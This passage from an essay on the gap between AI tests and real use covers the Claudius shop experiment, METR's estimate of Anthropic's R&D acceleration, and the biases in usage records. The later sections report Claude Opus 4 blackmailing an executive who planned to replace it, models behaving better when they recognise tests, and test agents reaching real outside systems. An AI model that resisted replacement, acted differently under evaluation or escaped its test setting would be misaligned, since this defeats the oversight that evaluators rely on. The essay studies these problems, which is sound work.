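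In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and costs, and added an AI "chief executive" and a separate agent for selling clothing. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London and a second machine in San Francisco, though it joked that the business "cannot yet reliably make a profit" even on its most popular items. The Decoder describes the business as profitable by the end of this phase. Both may be right, since the joke described the business when the shops opened.

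Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models. The company thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as looking up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The AI chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

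Legal problems and manipulation continued. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were keen until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A better model may know that law when asked about it, but a model running a shop needs to think of it unprompted when a customer suggests such a deal.

Andon Labs later released a second version of the simulation, in which suppliers may try to cheat the model, deliveries may arrive late and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The testers learned from the real shop what they had left out. Adding those problems is a practical way to make a test resemble real use, but it can't cover problems that nobody has met yet. Anthropic's third experiment was a marketplace rather than another year of shopkeeping, so it provides little evidence about whether Claudius's profits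 lasted.

### More than the tests allow

OpenAI's 10,000 agents had far more computing power for one question than a model normally gets for a benchmark task. AI companies also use their strongest models internally before outsiders can test them. A published score can therefore understate what a company is already doing with AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR did at Anthropic in late 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

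The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

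Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued for one sudden jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

The estimate comes from inside a company, but it describes a trend in laboratory figures. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade. Benchmarks could also fail to show progress, because a model that already solves 98% of a test can't improve much on it. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

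Measures of everyday work inside Anthropic give much larger numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

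Even if every employee really worked 12 times faster, models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. With AI they can try many more, but they may still have to wait for a training run, and most of the extra ideas may fail. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

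METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

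The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already.

In an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

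This case only partly supports the expectation that real use can exceed published figures. The company understated its own progress, but we don't know of a benchmark score that internal use clearly exceeded. Readers also can't fully check METR's conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

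Safety margins run out sooner when AI progress speeds up. Suppose a developer sets a margin that would cover six months of improvement at the old pace. The margin would last about four and a half months if progress were 1.3 times as fast, three months if it were twice as fast, and two months if it were three times as fast.

### When a test isn't contained

A test can also turn into real use by accident. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents at several companies.

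An AI agent in a security test has tools that would work just as well on a real company's computers, and a network setting may be the only thing that keeps it from reaching them. If that setting fails, the company bears the consequences, even though nobody decided to release the model. Keyboard studies don't carry this risk, because nobody receives what a volunteer types in the laboratory.

Such a failure matters for measurement too, because a tester who doesn't know what the agent is connected to no longer controls the test conditions. Evaluators who try to find the most a model can do also give it powerful tools and may remove its safeguards, so a leak from their test could do more harm than an ordinary customer's use of the same model.

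### Models that recognise tests

A typist in a laboratory knows that the session is a test, but a model has to infer this from the text it receives. Models have become fairly good at this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript the higher probability of being a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study. Newer models may well do better.

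Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 handle a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

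That comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever made some runs seem more real could also have made blackmail more likely. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this more directly by changing how much of a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. Models acted covertly less often when the reasoning included such remarks than when it didn't. METR (2026) raised the problem again in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct can make the result look too good.

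People also change when they know someone is watching. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, people looking up prices worked harder while the experimenter was in the room, whereas the models in these studies behaved better when tested.

Testing what an agent can do therefore requires different conditions from testing what it usually does. One success is enough to show that a model can write a working attack, even if the model had identified the situation as a test. To estimate how often a model blackmails people or hides its mistakes, testers need situations in which it behaves as it would in real use.

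Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 20% of the others. Testers will record misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% of cases. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave in 20% of real cases. If a new version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, the testers' figure falls to just under 2%, which looks like an improvement, but the rate in real use is still 20%.

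A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence when the model is good at spotting tests. A model may also mistake a real system for part of a test and do things it would avoid if it knew that real people would suffer. Telling models that everything is a test wouldn't solve the problem, and would be risky if the test turned out to let the model reach real systems.

### What usage records can and can't show

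Instead of using artificial tests, developers can study what their agents do for customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a large number of sessions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Half of the agent's turns, measured from a user's message until the agent stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

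METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time. Time horizons measure human working time, so the gap between this estimate and the 45 minutes doesn't mean that people used only a small fraction of the model's ability. Anthropic thought its models could work more independently than customers let them, but these two numbers can't show by how much.

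New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong.

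That is a reasonable reading, but a user who interrupts may have seen a mistake, remembered a requirement or changed their mind. Deleted words posed the same problem in the typing studies. A session that ends without a complaint is just as ambiguous, because the user may have got a working program or given up and written it themselves.

Users also choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose a company has 60 easy tasks, on which an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. The agent would complete 69 of the 100 tasks if it were given all of them. But if employees give it the easy tasks and only ten of the hard ones, its recorded success rate would be about 86%.

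Suppose a new version then succeeds on 50% of the hard tasks, and the employees start giving it all of them. The recorded success rate falls to 77%, although the agent has improved and does far more useful work. A manager who looked only at the records might conclude that the new version is worse.

Usage records tend to leave out the tasks for which people trust AI least. METR's later trial with software developers had the opposite selection bias, because developers withheld the tasks for which they most wanted AI. Either kind of data can be accurate about the tasks it includes but misleading about the full range of tasks.

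Companies could learn more by asking a random sample of users what they had wanted and whether they kept the result. Gaines and colleagues similarly asked people what they had meant to type on a smartwatch, which revealed more errors than outside judges had found by guessing. Someone who infers an agent's success from its logs may also miss failures, because a result can look sensible without being what the user asked for.
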